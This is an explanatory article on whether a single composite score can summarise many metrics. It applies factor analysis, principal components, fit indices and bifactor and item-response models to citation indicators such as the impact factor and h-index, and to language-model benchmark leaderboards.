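# Can one composite score summarise many evaluation metrics? What factor analysis shows for citation indicators, language-model benchmarks and AI safety scores

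## What a composite score is and what it claims

A composite score is one number that combines several metrics. A metric (or indicator) is a single measured quantity, such as a journal's citations per paper or the share of test questions an AI model answers correctly. People use composite scores to compare things that differ in several ways. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 of them, on subjects such as competitiveness and sustainability. Universities and funders judge researchers by citation indices, and several websites rank AI models by their average score over many tests.

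A single number is easier to read than a dozen, and it gives a ranking. It also loses information, and how much depends on how the metrics vary together across the things being scored. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for studying that joint variation. Researchers have applied it to citation indicators, to the test scores of language models (AI systems that read and produce text) and, most recently, to AI safety tests.

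### The table of units and metrics

Every composite score is calculated from a table. Each row is a unit being compared (a researcher, journal or AI model), and each column is a metric. *A principal component analysis of 39 scientific impact measures* (Bollen, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2009) used a table of roughly 7,000 journals and 39 measures of impact, some based on citations and others on logs of what readers requested on scholarly websites. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes the results, describes a table in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* with language models in the rows and nine evaluations in the columns. The firm combines each row into a single figure, the Intelligence Index.

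A column is usually already a summary of more detailed data. The journal impact factor, for example, summarises a journal's citations. Clarivate, which publishes the figure every year, defines it in its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) as the number of citations a journal received in one year to anything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 10 articles and reviews from 2023 and 2024, and 8 citations in 2025 to its items from those years, has a 2025 impact factor of 8/10 = 0.8. A bigger journal with 4,806 citations and 1,015 articles and reviews gets 4.7. The result also depends on which citations Clarivate chooses to count. The small journal in its example received 10 citations, which would give 1.0, but Clarivate excludes two because they involve retracted papers.

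The h-index is a similar score for a person. The physicist Hirsch proposed it in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the remaining papers have no more than h each. If the papers are listed from most to least cited, h is the last position that is no greater than the paper's number of citations. *Towards a Formal, Visual Framework of Emergent Cognitive Development of Scholars* (2017) gives the example of an author with six papers, five with 4 citations each and the sixth with 1. The fourth paper has enough citations, but the fifth would need 5, so h = 4. The same rule can be applied to a journal's papers.

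For AI models, the columns are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is often the percentage it gets right. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes current benchmarks as typically combining datasets, so one column may mix different kinds of material. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined how evenly models perform across the subdomains inside 19 benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, the overall score was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model is.

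A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, and a leaderboard average is the mean of a model's scores over several benchmarks or tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default rule in prominent suites of language tasks such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Averaging happens twice, first over the questions within each task and then across tasks. The second step is the main concern here, though the first can hide just as much.

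### Standardising, weighting and correlation

Four invented models and two invented benchmarks are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Science | Coding | Mean | Science, standardised | Coding, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 90 | +1.26 | +1.26 |
| Q | 80 | 60 | 70 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 70 | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| S | 50 | 50 | 50 | −1.26 | −1.26 |

Standardising puts columns on a common scale. It subtracts the column's average (70 for both benchmarks) from each score and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from that average (here 15.8). The standardised score is therefore z = (x − mean) / standard deviation, where x is the original score. A standardised score of +1.26 means the model scored 1.26 standard deviations above the average.

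Standardising doesn't change the ranking in this table because the two columns already have the same average and spread. But suppose the coding benchmark were marked out of 10, so that the coding scores were 9, 6, 8 and 5. The plain mean would then be 43 for Q and 34 for R, and Q would lead by nine points only because the science scores are on a larger scale. After standardising, the two models would tie again.

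Real leaderboards face this problem in several forms. On *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for the Slovak language, a good model should score above 95 on one task and is likely to score near 75 on another. A plain average treats a point on either task as worth the same, which *skLEP* calls a strong assumption. A one-point gain removes a fifth of the remaining errors at 95 but only a twenty-fifth at 75. *skLEP* therefore reports the average reduction in errors relative to a baseline model alongside the plain average. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), a leaderboard covering many languages, instead uses min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score on each task to 0 and the highest to 1 before averaging. Artificial Analysis includes in its index an Elo rating, which is calculated by comparing models' work in pairs and can run into the thousands. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides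 by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, so a rating of 1,000 enters the index as 0.25.

Once the columns are comparable, the usual composite is a weighted mean. One multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results:

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here k is the number of metrics, and the weights normally add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average, but the OECD handbook points out that this is still a weighting. The Intelligence Index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), but the evaluations within a category do not count equally. AA-Briefcase, a test built on multi-week office projects, makes up 15% of the index, while GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, makes up 5%. A loss of ten points on AA-Briefcase therefore cancels a gain of thirty on GDP.pdf. In any weighted mean, a higher score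 on one metric can offset a lower score on another, at a rate set by their weights.

Correlation measures how closely two columns move together. It is +1 when the units' standardised scores are identical in both columns, 0 when one column is no help in predicting the other with a straight line, and −1 when the standardised scores are exact opposites. Multiplying each unit's two standardised scores and averaging the products gives the correlation. For the four models, the products are about 1.6, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.6, which average 0.6. P and S raise the correlation because each does equally well or equally badly on both benchmarks, while Q and R lower it.

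A variant, Spearman's rank correlation, uses each unit's rank in the column instead of its score, so a few very large values cannot dominate the result. Bollen and colleagues used it for their journals and found a correlation of 0.79 between the impact factor and the journal h-index, which means the two rank journals in a similar though far from identical order. The impact factor correlated at only 0.22 with its counterpart for online usage, the average number of times readers used a journal's articles, so a journal's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

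### Ranking, recovery and a single property

The claim that one number summarises a table of metrics can mean three things. The weakest is a ranking claim, that the composite puts the units in an order the metrics jointly support. A stronger recovery claim is that one can estimate the separate metrics from the composite with little error. A single-property claim is that the composite measures one real characteristic of the units, such as a model's general ability. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

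For the four models, the ranking claim holds but the recovery claim fails. In five of the six pairs, one model beats the other on both benchmarks, and the mean ranks all five pairs correctly. In the sixth pair, Q and R, each model leads on one benchmark and their means are equal, so it is reasonable to rank them as tied. The recovery claim fails because a mean of 70 could belong to a model that is strong in science and weak in coding or to one with the opposite profile.

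Someone who knew only the means would guess 70 for all four of Q and R's scores and be ten points off each time. The squares of those four errors add up to 400, while the squared distances of all eight scores from their column averages add up to 2,000. The mean therefore captures 80% of the variation in the table. The remaining 20% is the entire difference between Q and R, which a company looking for a coding model would want to know.

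Hirsch's case for the h-index relies on this distinction. He argued that two scientists with similar h are comparable in overall impact even if their numbers of papers or citations are very different. He was claiming that h can rank scientists, and he accepted that those numbers can't be recovered from it. He also warned that a single number can never be more than a rough approximation to a many-sided profile.

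Published scores for AI models show the same loss. Raschka (2026), an online gallery of language-model designs, lists a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index for Mistral Large 4, with category values of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. A reader couldn't work out those four values from the total. They average 26.05, but Raschka calculates them himself and advises against using them to rebuild the official total, because Artificial Analysis freezes one of its inputs. The science value of 13.0 need not mean that the model is especially weak at science, since the science tests may be harder for every model. Telling which is true requires comparing the science values of other models.

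*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) makes such comparisons for 15 models that anyone can download. It sorted questions from dozens of benchmarks by subject and looked at pairs of models whose overall accuracy on the English questions differed by no more than five percentage points. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. When the differences within each subject were averaged for each pair, ignoring which model was ahead, the median was 4.70 points. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because differences that ignore direction cannot cancel out, and chance alone would therefore make the second figure larger. The ranking of models also depended on the subject. Of all 105 possible pairs, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Chance may also account for some of these reversals, where two models are nearly level. For pairs that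 really do change places, the metrics support no common order, and a composite score can show only one of the two.

The single-property claim needs a different kind of evidence, because it concerns what produces the figures in the table. The OECD handbook gives an example from an index of how ready firms are for electronic business. In 2003 the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website correlated at 0.88, so an average of the two would rank the units well and allow a fair guess at each percentage. But the two percentages could still measure either one thing or two different aspects of how firms take up technology, and the handbook advises against using statistics alone to decide which. The decision also depends on what the indicators are and what the index is for.

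Even when all the metrics measure a single property, you can't always work out the individual scores from the composite. For example, the total mark on an arithmetic test may be a good measure of arithmetic, even though no one could tell from it which sums a pupil got wrong.

Psychologists have worked on this problem for far longer than AI researchers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that benchmarks are built much like psychological tests, but that researchers often accept benchmark scores without the further evidence psychologists would ask for. Following the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, it asks for a theoretical reason behind the choice of tasks, questions and what counts as an error. It also asks that two independently built tests of the same ability correlate strongly. A high leaderboard average does not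 by itself supply that reason or show that correlation.

Makers of composites do not always say which claim they are making. Artificial Analysis calls its index a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", which sounds like a single property. But it recommends the index for comparing models, which requires only a sound ranking. The OECD handbook, by contrast, says that a composite should ideally capture multidimensional concepts that no single indicator can capture.

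Researchers disagree about how much a composite score can show. Some hold that one score is enough for most purposes. Hirsch suggested something more limited, that h may be a useful yardstick for comparing people who compete for the same resource, and he wanted many other factors considered alongside it. Others hold that one score hides parts that vary separately, and Bollen and colleagues conclude for this reason that no single indicator can adequately measure scientific impact. A third group regards a composite as a choice of weights, not a measurement. The OECD handbook's remark that weights are "essentially value judgements" can be used to support this view.

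## How factor analysis tests for a single dimension

If one property underlies a set of metrics, it produces a testable pattern in their correlations. The English psychologist Charles Spearman devised the first test for this pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Later methods allow for more factors and handle sampling error better, but they still compare the correlations a theory predicts with those in the data.

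### The tetrad test

Spearman compared children's school marks with their ability to tell apart similar tones, weights and shades. Children who did well on one of these tended to do well on the others, and he wanted to know whether a single ability explained this.

His method used two groups of metrics. The members of a group correlate because they have something in common, and the question is whether both groups have the same thing in common. He estimated the correlation between the two common elements as:

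(average correlation between the groups) / √(average correlation within group 1 × average correlation within group 2)

If a single ability accounts for all the correlations, the formula should give 1. Spearman tried it on 12 pairs of groups taken at random and got an average of 1.00, which is surprisingly neat for such small samples (one of his main school series had only 22 children). The result didn't hold everywhere. Marks for Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated at 0.66, two sets of French marks at 0.71, and the Latin marks with the French ones at 0.59 on average. The formula then gives 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86, so each pair of marks had something in common that the other pair lacked.

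The better-known version of the test came later. It uses two terms that recur in all the methods below. A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher posits to explain why metrics correlate, and a loading is the strength with which a metric depends on a factor. Suppose four metrics depend on one factor, with loadings λ₁ to λ₄, and have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their loadings, so r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₃₄ gives the product of all four loadings, and so does multiplying r₁₃ by r₂₄. Therefore:

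r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = 0

In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) calls the left-hand side the tetrad difference. He illustrates it with invented correlations among five mental tests. For four of them, the tetrad difference is 0.80 × 0.09 − 0.30 × 0.24 = 0. Any other choice of four also gives zero, because all the correlations follow from one factor with loadings of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.

The test can also fail. Suppose someone scores many language models on two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, and finds these correlations:

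| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The tetrad difference is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, not zero, so a single factor doesn't fully explain the correlations. The 1904 formula gives a correlation of 0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.75 between what the maths benchmarks have in common and what the coding benchmarks have in common, so the two are closely related but not the same. A leaderboard might still reasonably average the four scores, because all the correlations are high.

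In real data the tetrad difference is never exactly zero, because correlations from a sample contain random error. Spearman needed a formula for how large a difference chance alone would produce, and he describes finding one as the greatest trouble in developing his theory.

He also had to account for tests that were too similar. Scores for crossing out every letter *a* on a page and for crossing out every *e* correlated more strongly than a general ability could explain. He called what such tests share a group factor, which is a factor that affects two or more metrics in a set but not all of them. He then counted two tests as different as long as they satisfied the tetrad equation. This weakens the theory, because a researcher can explain away any failure by saying that the tests overlapped. The claim that one factor underlies a set of metrics can be proved wrong only if the researcher decides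 in advance which metrics belong in the set.

### The factor model

The tetrad test deals with one factor and four metrics at a time. The general model allows any number of either:

x = Λf + e

For one unit, x is the list of its standardised scores and f is the list of its values on the factors. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each metric and a column for each factor. The remainder e is the part of each score that the factors do not explain, which includes measurement error and anything peculiar to that metric. From this equation one can derive the correlations that the metrics ought to have:

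R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the matrix of correlations among the metrics. Φ holds the correlations among the factors, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ holds the variances of the remainders. Fitting the model means finding the loadings, factor correlations and remainder variances that bring R as close as possible to the observed correlations.

Ψ has entries only on its diagonal, so the remainders of different metrics do not correlate. The test depends on this restriction. If the remainders could correlate freely, they could account for the whole table and the factor would be unnecessary, as Radford Neal points out in a comment on dynomight's online essay *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021).

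With one factor, the model fits best when each of the four benchmarks has a loading of 0.82, which implies a correlation of 0.67 between every pair. That is 0.13 too low for two benchmarks in the same subject and 0.07 too high for two in different subjects. With two factors, one for maths and one for coding, the model fits exactly. Each benchmark has a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on the factor for its own subject and zero on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.75. The implied correlation between two benchmarks in the same subject is the product of their loadings, 0.8. For a maths and a coding benchmark, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors, giving 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

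A model with more factors usually fits better because it has more numbers to adjust. Here the two-factor model has five adjustable numbers (four loadings and one factor correlation) to account for six correlations, so it could still have failed to fit. It requires that r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃, which holds because all four correlations are 0.6. If the correlation between Maths 2 and Coding 2 had been 0.4, the products would have been 0.24 and 0.36, and the two-factor model would not have fit either.

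The test is better at ruling out a single factor than at establishing one, because a good fit doesn't prove that the factor causes the tests to correlate. According to dynomight, a perfect fit to one factor would mean that a single number describes how people in a population do on the tests, apart from noise. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small overlapping causes could satisfy the tetrad equation almost perfectly with no general factor among them.

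### Why a large first component is not enough

Many studies of composite scores use principal component analysis instead. A principal component is a weighted sum of the metrics. The first component is weighted to capture as much of the metrics' variance as possible. Each later component captures as much as possible of what is left, until there are as many components as metrics. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures. When the metrics are standardised, each has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for four metrics add up to 4.

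For the four benchmarks the eigenvalues are 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component is a plain sum of the four scores, each with a loading of 0.87, and it captures 3.0/4 = 75% of the variance. The second is the maths scores minus the coding scores and captures 15%. The last two are the differences between benchmarks in the same subject. The tetrad test has already ruled out a single factor, but someone who looked only at the first component would probably conclude that the benchmarks measure one thing.

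Positive loadings on every metric are not evidence that the metrics measure a single dimension. When every metric correlates positively with every other, a pattern known as a positive manifold, the first component must have positive loadings on all of them, whatever produced the correlations. The essay by dynomight describes physical tests, including hand grip and pull-ups, taken by 283 male students in Michigan. Most of the tests correlate positively and none negatively, so one can calculate a component of general fitness. That component may be a useful summary even if strength and coordination have different causes.

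Principal component analysis always returns a first component, even for unrelated metrics. It makes no prediction about the correlations, so it cannot fail as the factor model did above. A component is calculated from the metrics, whereas the factor model treats each metric as a combination of the factors and a remainder. Because a component has no separate term for the remainder, it includes some of the variance specific to individual metrics, which is why the benchmarks' loadings are higher on the first component (0.87) than on the best single factor (0.82).

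The size of the second component can also mislead. Suppose four other metrics depend on exactly one factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Their eigenvalues are 2.10, 0.91, 0.80 and 0.19. A single factor explains every correlation, yet the first component captures only 53% of the variance and the second eigenvalue is larger than the 0.6 found for the benchmarks. This happens because the two metrics with low loadings have large remainders. As Neal notes in his comment, looking for one dominant direction in the data is equivalent to testing for one factor only if every metric has the same amount of noise.

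The 75% is still evidence for the recovery claim, but it says much less about the single-property claim.

### Choosing the number of factors

With real data, no small number of factors fits exactly, so the analyst must decide when to stop adding them. One common rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture at least as much variance as a single metric. For the benchmarks, this rule keeps one component. Another rule uses a scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst keeps the components before the point where the curve flattens, which *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025) describes as an inflection point. The benchmarks' curve falls steeply from 3.0 to 0.6 and then gently to 0.2, so most people would again keep one component, though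 some might see the bend one place later and keep two.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with eigenvalues from random data. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same numbers of units and metrics as the real data and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst then keeps only the components of the real data whose eigenvalues are larger than those of their random counterparts. This allows for chance, because even unrelated metrics will produce a first eigenvalue above 1 in a small sample. According to *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015), much evidence shows that parallel analysis is among the most accurate of the classical rules.

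Parallel analysis comes in two versions, which give different results for the benchmarks. The version for components compares the eigenvalues of the ordinary correlation matrix with those from random data. With many units, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, and only one of the benchmarks' eigenvalues is larger, so this version keeps one component. The version for factors first replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the matrix with an estimate of how much variance the metric shares with the others, here 0.67. The eigenvalues become 2.67, 0.27, −0.13 and −0.13, and the random ones are close to zero, so this version keeps two factors. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) demonstrates a widely used program that plots both versions on the same graph, and in its example they give four components and four factors.

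The methods can disagree much more than this. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) analysed a very large set of measurements of computer code. Parallel analysis gave 22 factors, the Kaiser criterion gave 8, and the scree plot gave either 2 or 8, while theory predicted 5. The study started with 8 factors and dismissed 22 as unreasonable. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) used similar metrics and got 21 factors from parallel analysis, 5 from the Kaiser criterion and between 2 and 7 from the scree plot. It provisionally kept 7.

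Both papers warn that parallel analysis can keep too many factors in very large datasets. As the number of units grows, the eigenvalues of random data become almost equal, so even a trivial correlation between a few metrics is enough to produce a factor with a larger eigenvalue. Such a factor may not be due to chance but still be far too small to matter for a composite score.

Fit indices instead compare the observed correlations with those a particular model implies. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit per degree of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no metrics correlate, with 1 as the best value. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is an average of the gaps between the observed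 and implied correlations. *Perceived Vulnerability to Disease Scale* (2024) gives typical thresholds: an RMSEA below 0.08 is adequate and one of 0.1 or more is grounds for rejection, a CFI between 0.90 and 0.95 may be acceptable, and an SRMR of about 0.08 or less is reasonably good.

With many units, the one-factor model of the four benchmarks passes on SRMR (0.07) but fails on CFI (0.84) and RMSEA (0.47). The gaps of 0.13 and 0.07 between the observed and implied correlations are small enough to pass on SRMR. But because each benchmark has little variance of its own, the same gaps count as strong evidence against the model on the other two indices. If only one index were applied, the choice of index would therefore determine whether the model passes.

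Fit indices can also conflict with simpler criteria. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), two older criteria favoured a single factor for the questionnaire, while parallel analysis and the RMSEA favoured two (the RMSEA was 0.077 with two factors and 0.115 with one). The paper acknowledged that the data were inconclusive and chose two factors because earlier theory had distinguished between cognitive and emotional trust. That choice is defensible, but it means the analysis isn't independent evidence that trust has two parts.

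Analysts can also judge a model by how well it predicts data left out of the fitting. The method in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* hides the scores of some units on some metrics, fits models with different numbers of factors to the rest of the table, and selects the number that best predicts the hidden part. A model that has only fitted chance patterns should predict the hidden scores badly.

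Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used both fit indices and held-out predictions to compare statistical models of data from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The data showed whether more than 4,000 language models answered the questions in six benchmarks correctly. There were too many questions to analyse together, so the researchers drew 400 small random sets of questions and fitted each statistical model to every set. The last column below measures how well each statistical model distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the held-out data (the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). The figures are medians over the random sets.

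| Factors in the model | RMSEA | CFI | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| One general factor plus one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same, with the benchmark factors correlated | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The single general factor has a good RMSEA but a poor CFI. For the four invented benchmarks, by contrast, the RMSEA looked worse than the SRMR. The model in the bottom row fits the correlations best but is close to guessing when it predicts new answers. Hardy and colleagues attribute this kind of result to overfitting and prefer the simpler model in the row above. Their case is less clear than the medians suggest. When they averaged the results in another way, the AUC for the bottom row rose to 0.77, still well below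 the preferred model's 0.95. The two models tied at 0.24 on average absolute error, another measure of prediction.

They also caution against applying the usual thresholds mechanically, because researchers derived them from simulations with 200 to 500 units and fewer than 30 metrics. With about 4,000 units, very small discrepancies can affect the RMSEA without changing any substantive conclusion.

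### Rotation and the names of factors

Deciding that there are two factors doesn't determine what they are, because there is always more than one set of loadings that implies exactly the same correlations. Moving from one set to another is called rotation. The factors are like the axes of a graph on which the metrics are fixed points. Turning the axes changes every metric's coordinates (its loadings) but not the distances between the points. For the four benchmarks, each of the following solutions fits perfectly.

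| | Before rotation | Rotated, factors uncorrelated | Rotated, factors correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of each maths benchmark | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.89 and 0 |
| Loadings of each coding benchmark | 0.84 and −0.32 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 0 and 0.89 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Before rotation, the loadings suggest a general ability and a tendency to be better at one subject than the other. After an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, they suggest two independent abilities that every benchmark draws on to some extent. An oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate, gives two related abilities, each confined to its own subject. Most analysts prefer the oblique solution because it has the most zero loadings and is the easiest to describe. But all three solutions fit the correlations equally well, so "there is a general factor"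 and "there are two correlated factors" may be two descriptions of the same result.

Factor analysis returns columns of loadings, and a person then names each factor by looking at which metrics load on it. If both maths benchmarks were multiple choice and both coding benchmarks required a written program, the two factors could be called "choosing an answer" and "writing one" just as well as "maths" and "coding". Spearman found that marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated too strongly for a single general factor to explain. A talent for Latin could account for this, but so could the fact that some of the children had been learning Latin for longer than others.

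He was careful about his own general factor, g, too. He defined it only by where it could be found, as whatever the tests had in common, and compared this to betting on a playing card lying face down. He considered whether g deserved the name "intelligence" a separate question. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises the same concern about language models. When researchers apply factor models to benchmark scores, the dominant factor appears to reflect mostly model size, which developers chose and can look up.

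Rotation is used in exploratory factor analysis, where any metric may load on any factor and the analyst looks for a pattern afterwards. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies the pattern beforehand, for instance that the maths benchmarks have zero loadings on the coding factor, and then tests whether the model fits. These zeros fix the axes, so the factors cannot be rotated. Hardy and colleagues think the main advantage of confirmatory factor analysis over principal component analysis is that it tests a specific theory that could turn out to be wrong.

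That advantage disappears if the theory came from the same data. An exploratory analysis partly fits chance patterns in the data, and a confirmatory analysis of the same units will then appear to support the result. *Perceived Vulnerability to Disease Scale* therefore used separate data for the two stages.

Dropping metrics along the way creates a related problem. Someone who removes every metric that correlates weakly with the rest will end up with metrics that correlate strongly, but those correlations are little evidence about the wider set. Spearman complained that test makers did this while claiming to sample a person's abilities, and compared them to a grain seller who removes the inferior wheat from what should be a fair sample. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* also removed questions that did not load on any factor, which is sensible for a survey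 that people will use again.

### General and group factors in one model

In a bifactor model, every metric loads on a general factor and on a factor for its own group, and none of the factors correlate. The model suits the question of composite scores because it divides each metric's variance into a part shared with all the other metrics, a part shared only with its group, and a remainder.

For the four benchmarks, the correlation between subjects is 0.6 and can only come from the general factor. Each benchmark therefore has a general loading of √0.6, or 0.77. Benchmarks in the same subject correlate at 0.8, and the group factor has to supply the other 0.2, which requires a loading of √0.2, or 0.45. So 60% of the variance in each benchmark is general, 20% belongs to its subject and 20% is its own. (With only two benchmarks per subject, one has to assume that both load equally on the group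 factor. Three or more per group would allow the data to decide.)

This model fits exactly as well as the one with two correlated factors, and a person who thinks that one score is enough could cite the same table as a person who thinks it is not. The useful question is then how much of the composite comes from the general factor. Omega-hierarchical measures this for a total score:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

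The variance of a total of standardised scores is the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix, which is 12 for the benchmarks. The four general loadings add up to 3.10, and 3.10 squared is 9.6. Omega-hierarchical is therefore 9.6/12 = 0.80, so the general factor accounts for 80% of the variance in the total. The group factors account for another 13% and the remainders for 7%.

The general factor's share is larger in the total (80%) than in a single benchmark (60%) because adding up scores reinforces what they have in common, while what is specific to each partly cancels out. A high omega-hierarchical therefore supports using the total as a measure of the general factor, but it doesn't show that the subjects are interchangeable. Whether a separate maths score would add anything also depends on how reliable that score is. The statistician Shelby Haberman devised a test for this.

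Omega-hierarchical depends on the bifactor model used to calculate it, and bifactor models are flexible enough to fit many kinds of data. Hardy and colleagues checked for this by randomly shuffling the questions among the six benchmarks and refitting their models. A model that depended on the real groups should have fitted much worse. The flexible models could still fit strongly, so the researchers concluded that the benchmark labels explain only part of what the questions share beyond the general factor. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a bifactor model's group factors correspond to the abilities the benchmarks are named after.

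### Testing individual questions

The calculations so far treat a benchmark score as one metric, but a benchmark may measure several abilities. Checking this means analysing the answers to individual questions, called items, which are usually scored as right or wrong.

Ordinary correlations are a poor guide for such data. Suppose 90% of models answer an easy item correctly and 10% answer a hard one correctly. Suppose also that every model that gets the hard item right gets the easy one right. A single ability could explain this pattern perfectly, yet the correlation between the items is only 0.11. Two items of equal difficulty could have a correlation as high as 1. A factor analysis of these correlations might therefore find one factor for easy items and another for hard ones, even though all the items test the same ability.

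Item response theory (IRT) avoids this by modelling the chance of a correct answer. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a unit with ability θ answers an item correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a unit's ability θ equals b, its chance of success is 50%. When θ is one point above b, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

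This is a factor model in another form. Each item can be thought of as producing a hidden continuous score, and the answer is right if that score passes a threshold. If the hidden scores follow a one-factor model, the result is almost the same as the formula above. Discrimination replaces the loading λ and is approximately 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.6 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.3.

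The multidimensional version adds more abilities. Hardy and colleagues use a bifactor form, in which θ₀ is a model's general ability and θ₁ is its specific ability on the benchmark that contains the item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₀θ₀ + a₁θ₁ − b)))

If a₁ is zero for every item, only the general ability matters and this reduces to the two-parameter model, except that it expresses difficulty differently. A test for a single dimension therefore checks whether the extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would. A high value on one ability can make up for a low value on the other, as with metrics in a weighted mean. For example, when both discriminations are 1 and b is 0, a language model with a general ability of 1 and a specific ability of −1 has a 50% chance of success, the same as one with 0 on both.

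Both forms assume local independence, which means that once we know a unit's abilities, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. This is the same restriction as requiring Ψ to be diagonal. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of two items right, it should get both right 25% of the time. If it gets both right 40% of the time, the items share something the abilities don't capture, such as a passage of text they both refer to.

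Hardy and colleagues found pairs of items on the Open LLM Leaderboard that remained associated under every structure they tried, including the bifactor model. They suggest that some of this may come from differences in how models behave, such as how well they follow the required answer format. Items that penalise badly formatted answers would then correlate with each other, whatever subjects they are meant to test.

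## The case that one score is enough

The argument for a single score starts from the positive manifold, the pattern in which doing well on one metric usually goes with doing well on the others. When this pattern holds, a composite predicts most of the metrics, and reporting them separately adds little. People who hold this view believe that whatever the composite leaves out is too small or too noisy to be worth reporting, but they needn't believe that the metrics measure exactly one thing.

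A composite can also be more accurate than its parts, because errors in different metrics partly cancel. If 12 metrics depend on one factor and each pair correlates at 0.5, the factor accounts for 50% of the variance in any one metric but 92% of the variance in their average. A single score is also easy to use. A committee choosing between two candidates has to weigh the metrics against each other somehow, and a published formula at least does this the same way for everyone.

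### Hirsch's defence of the h-index

Hirsch defended the h-index by comparing it with five other measures. The number of papers doesn't measure their importance. Total citations may come mostly from a few big hits on which the researcher was one of many authors, and they give too much weight to review articles. Citations per paper penalise people who publish a lot. Counting only the papers above a certain number of citations, such as 50, requires an arbitrary threshold. Listing the citations of a person's five most-cited papers is just as arbitrary and doesn't produce a single number. The h-index doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold, because a researcher with a score of h has h papers with at least h citations each.

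He also argued that h gives a fair idea of total citations. In his simplest model, a researcher publishes p papers a year and each paper gains c citations a year. After n years, a paper needs to be at least h/c years old to have h citations, and there are p(n − h/c) papers of that age. Setting this number equal to h gives:

h = cn / (1 + c/p)

If a researcher publishes p papers a year and each gains c citations a year, total citations after n years are about pcn²/2. Someone who publishes two papers a year, each gaining six citations a year, has an h of 30 after 20 years and about 2,400 citations. That is 2.7 times h², but in real data Hirsch found that total citations were usually three to five times h². An h of 30 would then suggest between 2,700 and 4,500 citations, which is a useful but imprecise estimate.

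The model also implies that h grows in proportion to the length of a career. Hirsch therefore proposed dividing h by the years since a person's first paper when comparing researchers of different ages. He also noted that citing one's own work raises h much less than it raises total citations, because a self-citation affects h only when the cited paper is just short of the threshold.

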